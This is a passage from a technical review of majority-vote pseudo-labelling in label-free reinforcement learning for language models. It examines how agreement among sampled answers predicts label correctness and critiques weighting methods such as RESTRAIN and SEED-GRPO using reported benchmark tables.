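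The most common answer in a sample is sometimes not the model's most likely answer. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. With ten responses, the likelier answer wins 63% of votes, ties in 20% and loses 17%. With 64 responses, it loses only about 4%. Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 responses per prompt when training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC problems, and found that more responses made both the pseudo-labels and the accuracy steadier.

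### How often the majority is right

Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) tested the first premise most directly, in their paper on *RESTRAIN*, a training method that discounts low agreement. They drew 64 responses to each problem in a large mathematics set from two models, Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base. For both models, the majority answer was correct more often when the majority was larger, and much less often when it was small. They repeated the measurement with 32 responses after training Qwen3-4B-Base for 510 steps, and the proportion of majority answers that were correct fell almost linearly as the vote count fell.

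On mathematics problems, lower agreement means worse labels on average. This holds across the range of agreement, which a comparison at one cutoff would not establish. But a straight-line relation can have any slope, and $p$ would be a good estimate of the chance that the label is right if accuracy rose from 0% to 100% as the share did. If accuracy rose only from 20% to 60%, $p$ would exaggerate the difference between doubtful and confident votes. The later measurement also used problems the model had trained on, and that training had changed the agreement.

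Ding's audit gives figures for multiple-choice questions. For the audit, 53 members of a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 responses from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, with 50 responses for each vote. The table covers GPQA-Diamond. Its last column can be derived approximately from the other two and each model's overall accuracy.

| Model | Votes with at least 80% agreement | Majority right in those votes | Majority right in the rest |
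|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% | about 30% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 59% | 61% | about 39% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 72% | about 38% |
| gpt-4.1 | 77% | 52% | about 35% |

For every model, the majority answer was more likely to be correct when agreement was high than when it was low, but the size of the difference varied widely. With gpt-4.1-mini reasoning step by step, the setup closest to how reinforcement learning uses a model, the majority answer was nearly twice as likely to be correct when agreement was high. With gpt-4.1, the largest of the three models, almost half of the high-agreement majority answers were wrong. A few GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have a faulty answer key, so the true error rates are probably somewhat lower.

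Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller check on Anthropic's Claude models, with ten responses to each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those majority answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, 20% were wrong.

Agreement predicted correctness better on AIME than on GPQA. The rank correlation between the majority share and whether the majority answer was correct (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) ranged from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. This difference would be expected, because AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so two wrong answers rarely match by chance.

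Accuracy at a given share still depends on the model, even on one type of problem. Zuo and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answer on AIME 2024 had a 16.6% share of responses and was right 37% of the time. In Ding's AIME runs, gpt-4.1's most common answer had an average share of 46% and was right 17% of the time. With $s = p$, Qwen's more accurate labels would get about a third of the weight of gpt-4.1's. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because many of gpt-4.1's confident AIME errors contained no answer that a program could extract. A voting program should treat such responses as abstentions, because otherwise it can count repeated failures as agreement.

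Using nine responses per problem, Li and Long counted outcomes on MATH-500 without sorting them by agreement. Their results show how often the vote is still wrong on an ordinary benchmark.

| Outcome for the correct answer | gpt-4.1-mini | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Leads outright | 70.6% | 70.8% |
| Ties for the lead | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Appears but loses | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Never appears | 21.8% | 20.6% |

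The vote was wrong on more than a quarter of the problems for both models. In about three quarters of those cases, none of the nine responses had the right answer, so no rule for counting votes could have produced a correct label. These figures probably overstate the models' mistakes a little, because Li and Long compared answers as normalised text and cut responses off at 1,024 tokens.

### A shared mistake survives any number of samples

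Wang and colleagues split the error of a majority label into two parts. One is finite-rollout variation, where the sample elects an answer that isn't the model's favourite. The other is population-majority bias, where the favourite itself is wrong. In their simplified analysis with two possible answers, if $\rho$ is the probability of a correct response and $N$ the number of responses, the chance that the sample misses the favourite is at most

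$$e^{-2N(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

For $\rho = 0.7$, the bound is 0.45 with ten responses and 0.006 with 64. It is the same for $\rho = 0.3$, but in that case the most likely answer is wrong, so drawing more responses makes a wrong label nearly certain.

Sampling more responses can make majority-vote labels less accurate. If 40% of responses to a question are correct and the other 60% give the same wrong answer, the correct answer wins outright in 17% of ten-response votes and about 4% of 64-response votes.

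Wang and colleagues recorded an extreme case on AIME 2025 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which answered under 1% of the questions correctly before training. During training, the pseudo-labels stayed almost entirely wrong, but the majority share climbed steadily towards 1, and accuracy ended at zero. By then agreement was no guide to correctness, because training had produced it directly. So a reliability curve measured before training can become useless during training. Their own method, which makes more cautious updates where agreement is low, also collapsed in this setting. They therefore treat the majority share as a sign of whether another vote would give the same answer, and say that it does not settle whether the label is correct.

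Even strong models can repeat the same mistakes when the prompt changes. In Ding's audit, on 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person who ran them, though each wrote their own prompt. Different models can also share mistakes, which limits the benefit of using them as voters. When gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with the 38% expected if their errors were unrelated.

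More complex measures of agreement fail on these errors for the same reason. As Althoubi (2026) recounts in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied questions on which all fifteen samples gave the same wrong answer. They measured the probability that semantic entropy is higher for a wrong answer than for a right one; guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46 for errors that did not. It can fall below 0.5 because a unanimous wrong answer has no entropy, while many correct answers have some. Tan and colleagues also found that these unanimous errors were no rarer in larger models.

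Step-by-step reasoning appears to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with its reasoning mode on and off, and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If three of four wrong responses give 12 and one gives 30, three of the six possible pairs match, so the probability is 0.5. This probability was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.14 to 0.26 on AIME. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the responses were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. A reasoning model therefore produces fewer bad labels, but the bad labels that remain tend to have a larger majority share.

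An agreement weight gives its highest value to a confident consensus, even when it is wrong. GRPO gets no signal from a prompt when all the responses agree, so a unanimous mistake does no direct harm, but training on that prompt cannot correct it either. Large majorities that fall short of unanimity are more dangerous, because the weighted signal is strongest there. If eight of ten responses share a mistake and the other two are correct, the weight keeps 80% of the push toward the wrong answer.

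### Four causes of a split vote

A majority share of 0.5 can come from a hard question, a badly posed one, a question with several valid answers, or a program that counts equivalent answers as different. The best weight differs in each case.

Suppose a model answers a hard question ten times, such as finding the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13. Five responses might correctly reach 9 while the other five make separate slips and give five different numbers. The label, which is the most common answer, is then right and the model has something to learn, so the prompt should get close to full weight. But if five responses make the same slip and only two reach 9, the label is wrong and the weight should be near zero. The share of responses that match the label is 0.5 in both cases. The margin over the second most common answer is 0.4 in the first case and at least 0.2 in the second, so it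 doesn't identify the wrong label either.

A badly posed question should get no weight, however much the responses agree. Suppose a generated problem asks for the diagonal of a rectangle with perimeter 10 and area 10. Routine algebra gives $\sqrt{5}$, but no such rectangle exists, because a perimeter of 10 allows an area of at most 6.25. If half the responses answer $\sqrt{5}$ and half notice the contradiction, the share $p$ is 0.5 and an agreement weight removes only part of the signal. If nine in ten answer $\sqrt{5}$, the weight rises to 0.9 (with $s = p$), even though the question is still badly posed.

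Majority voting can penalise correct responses when a prompt has several valid answers. A model asked for a prime number between 20 and 30 might output 23 in six responses and 29 in four. All ten are correct, but majority voting rewards the six and penalises the four. Lowering the prompt's weight reduces the mistaken penalty, but it also reduces the deserved reward. It would be better to reward both answers, but no weight on the whole prompt can do that.

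Such questions are common in some datasets. *AmbigQA* (2020) collected 14,042 annotations for questions from an existing question-answering dataset. Many of the questions were ambiguous in ways that their wording alone did not reveal. In *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) estimate that 27.6% of the training questions in MuSiQue have more than one valid answer. MuSiQue's questions require several linked facts, and different chains of facts can lead to different defensible answers. Competition mathematics has far fewer such questions, because problem writers usually aim for a unique answer.

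The last cause is a fault in the software. If six responses give 1/2 and four give 0.5, a program that compares text reports $p = 0.6$ even though the vote is unanimous and correct. Plain GRPO then gives each of the four an advantage of −1.22 for writing the answer as a decimal. The fix is to merge the two forms, after which $p$ is 1 and the prompt gives no signal. A smaller weight would only make the error harder to notice. Althoubi found a related fault in which one model seemed to give 20 different answers on a four-option benchmark. Removing the responses that matched no option left exactly four answers.

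Of these cases, a low weight is right only for the defective question and the hard question with a wrong label. How well it works depends on how often each case occurs in the training set, which differs between hand-checked competition problems and questions a model wrote for itself.

### Answers that need grouping before anyone can count them

Deciding which free-text answers agree can take several steps, as in A²Search. Zhang and colleagues had five search-capable models answer each of 49,938 questions 16 times. A language model removed answers equivalent to the reference answer, and a program then dropped exact duplicates. Four other models voted on whether the evidence in each search supported its answer. Finally, a language model grouped equivalent answers, such as "five" and "5", or "2001 fiscal year" and "fiscal year 2001".

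The procedure found alternative answers for 19.0% of the questions. Before the evidence check, 208,829 candidate answers differed from the reference. The procedure accepted alternatives from 19,529 searches, or about one candidate in eleven. On these questions, most answers that differed from the reference were wrong, but a noticeable minority were legitimate.

A²Search then trains on all the accepted answers. The reward rises with an F1 score, which combines the proportion of a response's answers that are valid with the proportion of all valid answers that the response includes. If two answers are valid and a response gives one of them, those proportions are 1 and 0.5, and the score is 0.67. This treats the prime-number question correctly, but it can't replace majority voting on unlabelled data because the procedure starts from a reference answer. It also discards all of a model's alternatives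 on any question for which that model never produced the reference.

Without a reference answer, measured agreement depends on the rule for grouping answers. A strict rule might put ten explanations of the same event in ten groups, for a share of 0.1, while a loose rule puts them all in one, for a share of 1. Some sets of answers can't be grouped consistently. For example, "the early 1990s" is compatible with both "1991" and "1993", which are incompatible with each other. On such tasks, an agreement weight would depend as much on how the grouping model sorts answers as on the policy's uncertainty.

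Asking a model to judge the answers does not solve this problem. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites a finding that model judges without a reference answer agree with human experts mainly on questions the judges could have answered correctly themselves. A judge that is a copy of the policy is therefore likely to be unreliable on the questions where the policy's majority answer is wrong.

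*G-Zero* (2026) does not use agreement. One model writes a question and a hint, and a second model answers the question both with and without the hint. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, then trains the second model to prefer the hinted response. A score based on the hint's effect determines which pairs are used. The method works for open-ended tasks because it doesn't need to decide whether two responses give the same answer. It assumes that a hint improves the response instead of assuming that the majority is right. Because there is no vote, there is no majority share from which to compute an agreement weight.

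## Fixed weights, live weights and weights based on entropy

Methods that weight prompts by the model's agreement with itself differ in when they measure that agreement. Agent0 measures it before each training stage, and AnchorLoop measures it at every step. In RESTRAIN, Yu and colleagues measure it once for each prompt, using the frozen starting model, and keep the resulting weight until training ends. They also ran the method with live weights and with no weights, so their experiments come closer than Agent0's to isolating the effect of prompt weights. The results are still hard to interpret because RESTRAIN also changes two other parts of majority training.

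### Spreading the vote over every answer

Majority training picks one pseudo-label. RESTRAIN takes every distinct answer in the group as a pseudo-label in turn, computes the ordinary GRPO loss for each, and adds the losses with weights that depend on the votes. If answer $j$ has a share $f_j$ of the responses, its weight is

$$w_j = \frac{g(f_j)}{\sum_\ell g(f_\ell)}, \qquad g(f) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(f-k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

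Yu and colleagues describe $g$ in words, as a Gaussian that increases with $f$. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-ran the method and give the formula in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*. The default width $\sigma$ is 0.5. Neither group gives the centre $k$. The calculations here use $k = 1$, because it is the only value from 0 to 1 for which the Gaussian increases over the whole range of shares.

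Suppose eight of 16 responses answer 12, five answer 7 and three answer 30. The three weights are 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21. A response ending in 12 has an advantage of +1.00 when 12 is the label, −0.67 when 7 is and −0.48 when 30 is. At the start of an update, before clipping matters, the weighted sum is

$$0.48 \times 1.00 - 0.31 \times 0.67 - 0.21 \times 0.48 \approx +0.17.$$

The same sum gives −0.13 for responses ending in 7 and −0.25 for those ending in 30. Plain majority training would give +1.00 to responses with the majority answer and −1.00 to these two groups. Most of the training signal cancels out in the sum, and how much cancels depends on $\sigma$. The table lists the advantages in this example alongside the average benchmark scores that Yu and colleagues report for each $\sigma$.

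| $\sigma$ | Answer with 8 votes | 5 votes | 3 votes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (majority only) | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 37.5 |
| 0.25 | +0.72 | −0.64 | −0.86 | 42.2 |
| 0.5 | +0.17 | −0.13 | −0.25 | 51.0 |
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.03 | 37.0 |
| Infinite (equal weights) | −0.05 | 0.00 | +0.14 | 37.6 |

Equal weights favour the rarest answer, because GRPO gives larger positive advantages to rarer successes. Yu and colleagues found that training collapsed even sooner with equal weights than with majority labels. They attribute this to noise in the rare answers, which the reversed sign in the last row would make worse.

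Vote spreading is therefore itself an agreement weight, though Yu and colleagues don't present it as one. With a vote of 14 to two, the advantages keep 64% of their usual size, compared with 17% in the example above. If six responses agree and the other ten all differ, the leading answer's advantage is +0.07, compared with +1.29 under plain GRPO. A clear winner with scattered rivals is often right, so shrinking its advantage this much may discard useful training signal.

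### The penalty and the prompt weight

The second part of RESTRAIN applies when the top answer has fewer than $\kappa$ votes, with $\kappa = 3$ by default. It then treats every answer as wrong. It sets all rewards to zero, which makes all the GRPO advantages zero, and subtracts a constant $\delta = 1$ from each advantage, so all 16 responses get an advantage of −1.

The third part is the prompt weight. Before training, the frozen model answers each prompt $n$ times, and $c_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of votes for its most frequent answer. The weight is

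$$u_x = g\!\left(\frac{c_{\text{ref}}}{n}\right),$$

and it multiplies the prompt's whole loss, including any penalty. With $k = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, it is 0.27 for three votes out of 16, 0.46 for six, 0.61 for eight, 0.88 for twelve and 1 for a unanimous vote. If the frozen model gave its top answer six votes on the example prompt, the final advantages are +0.08, −0.06 and −0.11.

The prompt weight rises by a factor of 1.6 between a vote of eight and a vote of fourteen. The share of the signal that remains after vote spreading rises by a factor of nearly four between the two examples above. A run without prompt weights therefore still has the steeper of RESTRAIN's two agreement weights.

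Removing the prompt weight also changes the penalty. A prompt on which the frozen model never got more than two matching answers has a weight of at most 0.22, which reduces its penalty per response from −1 to between −0.22 and 0. Without prompt weights, the full penalty applies to these prompts, which incur it most often, at least early in training.

### What the ablations show

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 competition problems without their answers, for up to 20 passes. They tested it on four mathematics benchmarks and two sets of multiple-choice science questions, MMLU-STEM and GPQA-Diamond. The mathematics column in the table is the average of the four benchmark scores.

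| Version | MATH-500 | Mathematics | MMLU-STEM | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RESTRAIN | 83.0 | 46.1 | 80.9 | 51.0 |
| No prompt weights | 82.7 | 46.3 | 63.8 | 47.7 |
| No penalty | 77.3 | 40.8 | 56.4 | 42.1 |
| No vote spreading | 67.3 | 33.0 | 59.3 | 37.5 |
| TTRL | 76.3 | 40.0 | 59.4 | 42.2 |
| GRPO with gold labels | 85.0 | 49.0 | 73.7 | 51.4 |
| Starting model | 68.0 | 34.3 | 58.3 | 38.0 |

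Dropping the prompt weights lowered the average score by 3.3 points, the smallest drop of the three. Nearly 90% of the drop came from MMLU-STEM, and most of the rest from GPQA-Diamond. The version without prompt weights did very slightly better on mathematics, the subject of the training problems. If the weights had protected the model from learning wrong mathematics, removing them should have lowered its mathematics scores.

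RESTRAIN, trained only on unlabelled mathematics, beat training with gold labels by 7.2 points on MMLU-STEM. Yu and colleagues suggest that gold labels cause overfitting to mathematics, but the score may reflect answer formatting rather than scientific knowledge. OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, their other model, began at 8.6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to state a usable choice. Qwen3-4B-Base began much higher, but some of its later gain could also come from stating usable choices more often. The headline result that RESTRAIN nearly matches gold labels also depends on this benchmark, since the gap in mathematics is 2.9 points.

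Without vote spreading, the model finished below its starting score and 4.7 points below TTRL. That version combined ordinary majority labels with fixed prompt weights and the penalty, so weighting the prompts was not enough to prevent the drop. The penalty may have caused it. Yu and colleagues did not rule this out by testing majority labels with prompt weights alone, which would be the closest match to ADPO's agreement weight.

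One of two reported rows is probably a copying error, because the scores for a penalty threshold of $\kappa = 8$ match those for the version without vote spreading on all six benchmarks. The $\kappa = 8$ row is the more doubtful of the two, because the run with $\sigma = 0$, which also puts all the weight on the majority answer, independently averaged 37.5.

The full method also depends on several settings being right at once. In the sweeps of $\sigma$, $\delta$ and $\kappa$, the default scored 51.0 and no other value scored above 44.0. Thresholds of two and five scored 42.5 and 43.0. Peaks this narrow call for caution when the sweeps use the same benchmarks as the main result, because a lucky run at the chosen setting would produce a similar peak.

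An outside comparison by Wang, Liu and colleagues did not find the large gain. They trained on the same set of problems for a single pass, with 32 responses per prompt for the vote and 16 for the update. On eight benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 26.2 with RESTRAIN and 27.0 with TTRL. RESTRAIN also averaged lower on Qwen3-1.7B-Base (17.0 against 18.4) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (22.4 against 23.5), but slightly higher on Qwen3-8B-Base (34.8 against 34.5). On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the 4B model scored almost the same with both methods (35.2 against 35.4).

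This comparison does not contradict the claim that RESTRAIN is more stable. The runs in this comparison lasted about 211 steps, and the experimenters kept the checkpoint that scored best on a validation set, which hides any later collapse. Yu and colleagues saw TTRL collapse after about 50 steps while RESTRAIN kept improving. Together, the results are consistent with RESTRAIN helping mainly by letting training run longer, but they don't support a general gain of nine points.

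### Ignoring a prompt or penalising it

Setting $\delta = 0$ gives the least certain prompts, those below the threshold, a weight of zero in the reward-based update. This is the limiting case of an agreement weight, and it averaged 41.7. The version without the penalty, which trains on those prompts with spread votes, averaged 42.1, so discarding them brought no benefit.

Vote spreading may explain why. If two responses agree and the other 14 all differ, the mean absolute advantage is about 0.005 after spreading, compared with 0.66 under plain GRPO, so such prompts had almost no signal left to discard. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether discarding them would help ordinary majority training, where their signal is large.

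Penalising them made a much bigger difference. The average was 44.0 with $\delta = 0.1$ and 51.0 with $\delta = 1$, then fell to 39.1 with $\delta = 2$ and 37.9 with $\delta = 5$. Yu and colleagues explain the gain as a push away from unreliable reasoning, towards other approaches. The average effect of the penalty can be worked out for fresh samples and before clipping. If $M$ is the number of votes for the top answer, the average update that the penalty adds on one prompt, leaving out the prompt weight, is

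$$-\frac{\delta}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{M<\kappa\}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big] = -\frac{\delta}{n}\,\nabla_\theta \Pr(M<\kappa).$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{M<\kappa\}$ is 1 when the penalty applies and 0 otherwise, and the equality is the usual policy-gradient identity, applied to a whole group of responses. On average, the penalty lowers the probability that no answer in a group gets three votes. It trains the model to agree with itself more, whether or not the answer is correct. On a prompt where the responses are always scattered, that probability is 1 and barely changes with the parameters, so the penalty adds only noise to the gradient.

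This makes the nine-point gain rather surprising, because majority training already produces too much agreement. Perhaps the penalty mainly discourages responses that ramble or end without a clear answer, since those rarely match any others. Yu and colleagues don't report which responses became rarer.

*What If Consensus Lies?* uses a more selective penalty. It marks an answer as wrong only if fewer than 12.5% of responses give it and the model's token-by-token uncertainty on those responses is at least average for the prompt. The method subtracts the penalty from the reward before GRPO normalises, so penalising some responses raises the normalised rewards of others in the group. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it scored 21.9 on AIME 2024 and 36.1 on AMC, while RESTRAIN's published scores are 16.7 and 40.0. The scores are only loosely comparable because RESTRAIN's come from one deterministic response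 per question and the others are averages over 16 samples.

### When the weight follows the policy

The timing test compared training with fixed prompt weights, with weights recomputed from the current policy, and with no prompt weights. Training with recomputed weights collapsed at around 100 steps. The unweighted model at first learned slightly faster than the model with fixed weights, but the fixed-weight model soon overtook it. After about 1,500 steps, the unweighted model's accuracy became unstable and dropped sharply, while the fixed-weight model's accuracy kept improving.

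A feedback loop could explain the early collapse. Suppose a wrong answer leads with six votes out of 16, which gives a live weight of 0.46. The update makes that answer more probable, and some steps later it gets twelve votes. The live weight is now 0.88, so each unit of advantage counts almost twice as much. The prompt also has more influence on the shared parameters relative to prompts whose votes remain split. A fixed weight would have stayed at 0.46 as the policy changed.

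Yu and colleagues froze the weights to prevent this kind of loop, but they report only accuracy for the collapsed run, so we don't know how its weights moved. Two simpler explanations for the collapse look unlikely. Live weights approach 1 as agreement rises, which removes the discount, but the run with no discount lasted about 1,500 steps. Live weights also keep the penalty weak, since a prompt that incurs it has a current weight of at most 0.22, but Yu and colleagues trained a version with no penalty for 510 steps and describe it as converged. The remaining explanation is that live weights shift influence towards prompts on which agreement is growing, whether or not the answers are right.

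Not every form of the loop makes training fail, however. Vote spreading also depends on the current votes, yet the run that used it without prompt weights lasted 1,500 steps. AnchorLoop recomputes ADPO's weight at every step and still scored above Agent0. Adding a live prompt weight to vote spreading may have made the total weight too steep.

Wang, Liu and colleagues show more cleanly that a live weight can help. Their method in effect weights each prompt by how stable its majority is. For each response, it repeatedly draws 15 companions from a pool of 32 responses and holds a hypothetical vote. Each vote produces a reward, and the method averages the resulting advantages. When the vote is close, a response wins in some draws and loses in others, so its positive and negative advantages partly cancel and the whole prompt gets a smaller update.

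Averaging also shrinks the updates, so they tried two ways to restore their size. One multiplies the whole batch by a common factor, which keeps the differences between prompts. The other rescales each prompt separately, which removes them. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the first averaged 37.1 on eight benchmarks and the second 35.3, while no rescaling gave 35.6. The 1.8-point gap between the two methods is credible, because the standard deviation across five training runs was about 0.5 points per benchmark. These runs ended after about 211 steps, twice as long as RESTRAIN's live weights lasted but much too short to show a collapse at step 1,500.

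A fixed weight has a drawback too, because it doesn't change as the model improves. If the starting model's most common answer got three of 16 votes, the prompt keeps a weight of 0.27 through all 20 passes, even if the model learns to solve it in the second. The labels can still change, because RESTRAIN draws them from the current policy.

### Weights based on semantic entropy

*SEED-GRPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also shrinks the updates on prompts where the model's answers disagree, but its rewards come from gold labels. Any benefit from the weighting must therefore come from something other than limiting the effect of bad labels.

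They argue that scattered answers show that a problem is beyond the model's current ability, and that large updates on such problems make learning unstable. They compare the weighting to a curriculum in which easier material counts for more. They also warn of noisy rewards on hard problems. With gold labels, that could only mean something like a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, which happens but is much rarer than a wrong majority.

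The method computes the semantic entropy $\mathrm{SE}$ of $G$ responses, grouping them by final answer, and multiplies the advantages:

$$\hat{A}_i = A_i \cdot f\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{SE}}{\ln G}\right).$$

Dividing by $\ln G$, the largest possible entropy, puts the ratio between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues compare linear, exponential and "focal" versions of $f$ but give no formula for any of them. Their default is the linear version with a sensitivity $\alpha$ of 0.02.

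If the linear function is $f(x) = 1 - x$, a prompt with eight different answers gets a weight of 0.98, the lowest possible, and one with a four-four split gets 0.993. By comparison, RESTRAIN's prompt weight ranges from 0.17 to 1. Changing the relative influence of prompts by at most 2% seems unlikely to improve a model noticeably.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless report a large gain. With their weighting, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.6 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.4 for their baseline, Dr. GRPO. But 56.6 was their best result, and three runs with the same settings averaged 54.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0. The weighted model also trained for 928 steps, and the baseline for 400. A weighted run of 384 steps, the closest match in training length, scored 40.0 on AIME 2024 and 81.4 on MATH, compared with the baseline's 43.3 and 80.0. AIME has 30 problems, so the AIME scores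 differ by one problem.

The ablation of $\alpha$ supports the same conclusion. The average was 52.7 at 0.01, 56.6 at 0.02 and 54.6 at 0.03. With $f(x) = 1 - x$, moving from 0.01 to 0.02 changes each weight by at most 0.01, yet the average rose by 3.9. This rise more plausibly comes from variation between runs and from choosing the best one. If the exponential version is $e^{-x}$, it differs from the linear version by at most 0.0002 at $\alpha = 0.02$, so comparing the two could not show anything about the shape of the weight either.

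Doubling the number of responses per prompt to 16 raised the average to 58.2. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a better estimate of entropy. But a larger group also gives GRPO-style training a better baseline and more chances of a correct response, and they did not run Dr. GRPO with 16 responses. Longer training, more samples and the choice of the best run can account for much of the reported gain. A run of equal length with $f = 1$ would show how much of the gain remains, unless the actual $f$ is far steeper than $1 - x$.

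The printed entropy formula has a separate problem. Chen and colleagues define semantic entropy in the standard way, with each answer's term weighted by its probability, but their practical estimate gives every answer equal weight:

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k,$$

where $K$ is the number of distinct answers and $p_k$ the probability of answer $k$. Using vote shares for these probabilities, a vote of nine to one gives $(0.105 + 2.303)/2$, or about 1.20. The definition gives $0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 2.303$, or about 0.33. For a five-five split, both formulas give 0.69. The printed estimate therefore treats a nearly unanimous vote as more uncertain than a tie and would discount it more. With a maximum discount of 2%, the mistake would hardly matter here, but it would with a steeper function.

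Dr. GRPO omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a difference that matters for prompt weights generally. That division gives a weakly supported majority its large positive advantages. Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested it in training without gold labels by replacing GRPO's advantages with a fixed +1 for majority responses and −1 for the rest. Accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500.

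Apart from a constant that cancels on average, these fixed advantages equal GRPO's multiplied by $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the same factor by which GRPO already favours evenly split votes. The factor is 0.60 when nine responses in ten agree and 0.80 when two in ten do, so the change helped even though it discounts confident prompts more than doubtful ones. Some of a prompt weight's effect in GRPO may come from undoing the division by the standard deviation. SEED-GRPO can't have gained this way, because its baseline had already removed that division.

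Better evidence for entropy weights comes from a paper that criticises them. In *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that entropy ignores the rewards and can down-weight the prompts the model could learn most from. They re-implemented the core of SEED-GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and reached 68.5% on MATH-500, below the published 75.4%. But when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on question answering, entropy weights clearly beat plain GRPO. Accuracy rose from 66.2% to 71.8% on NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts. The F1 score rose from 50.0 to 57.3 on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents.

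The variation between runs also fell, from 1.5 points to 0.5 on NarrativeQA and from 2.9 to 1.3 on HotpotQA. These tasks have reference answers, so smaller updates on uncertain prompts can apparently make training more stable even without majority labels. The same effect could explain ADPO's gain of about two points in Agent0, in which case the gain would not show that the weight protected the executor from wrong labels.

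## How much wrong labels change the direction of training

Labels with low agreement are, on average, more likely to be wrong. But the case for weighting by agreement also depends on wrong labels harming training, and Wilson and colleagues give the best reason to doubt that they do much harm. In their first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on about two thirds of the prompts, yet training on it moved the model in nearly the same direction as gold labels would have. They argue that the number of errors matters less than whether errors on different prompts push the parameters the same way.

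### One update for the whole batch

A GRPO step does not train on prompts one at a time. With freshly sampled responses, prompt $i$ contributes the gradient

$$g_i = \sum_j \hat{A}_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x_i),$$

and the optimiser receives the sum $G$ of these gradients over all the prompts in the batch. Every $g_i$ moves the same parameters, so it changes the answers to other prompts too.

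Wilson and colleagues took a small step along one prompt's gradient on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. This changed that prompt's own output only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as an equal step along a different prompt's gradient. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in its output on two Qwen3 models. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a batch of 64, the share was 0.83%. In a batch of eight, it ranged from 3% to 30%.

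These percentages make the prompt's own influence look smaller than it is. The measure of change grows about a hundredfold when the step grows tenfold, so it scales with the square of the step. Taking square roots, a share of 0.38% corresponds to about 6% of the size of the change, and 0.83% to about 9%. The rest of the batch still outweighs the prompt, but by a factor of ten to thirty rather than several hundred.

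### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let $G_{\text{gold}}$ be the update from gold labels and $G_{\text{mv}}$ the update from majority labels on the same responses. Wilson and colleagues split the second into two parts:

$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp,$$

where $E_\perp$ is perpendicular to $G_{\text{gold}}$. The number $\beta$ is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that majority labels fail to deliver. $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, and $R_\perp$ is its length divided by that of $G_{\text{gold}}$. Shrinkage works like a lower learning rate. Only misdirection turns the model somewhere else.

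Suppose a model has two parameters, and gold labels would give each of four prompts the update (1, 0), for a total of (4, 0). Two of the labels are wrong. If the wrong labels add errors of (0, 1) and (0, −1), the total is still (4, 0). If both add (0, 1), the total is (4, 2), which is 27° off the gold direction. If both add (−0.5, 0), the total is (3, 0), which is 25% shorter but points in the same direction.

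With four prompts, the errors cancelled by luck. With 400 prompts and 200 errors of random sign, the errors typically add up to about √200, or 14, and the update is only 2° off. But if the 200 errors all have the same sign, the update is (400, 200), which is still 27° off, and a larger batch doesn't reduce the angle.

Real gold gradients also differ a lot between prompts, so their common direction needs a large batch to emerge. Let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction of prompts with wrong labels, and let $s_e$ and $s_g$ be the typical sizes of one prompt's error and one prompt's gold gradient. Let $\rho_e$ be the average alignment (roughly, the cosine) between the errors of two prompts, and $\rho_g$ the same for their gold gradients. For a batch of $B$ prompts,

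$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

The table shows this for labels that are wrong half the time, with $s_e = s_g$, no shrinkage and $\rho_g = 0.02$, which is close to the value measured on Qwen3-4B-Base.

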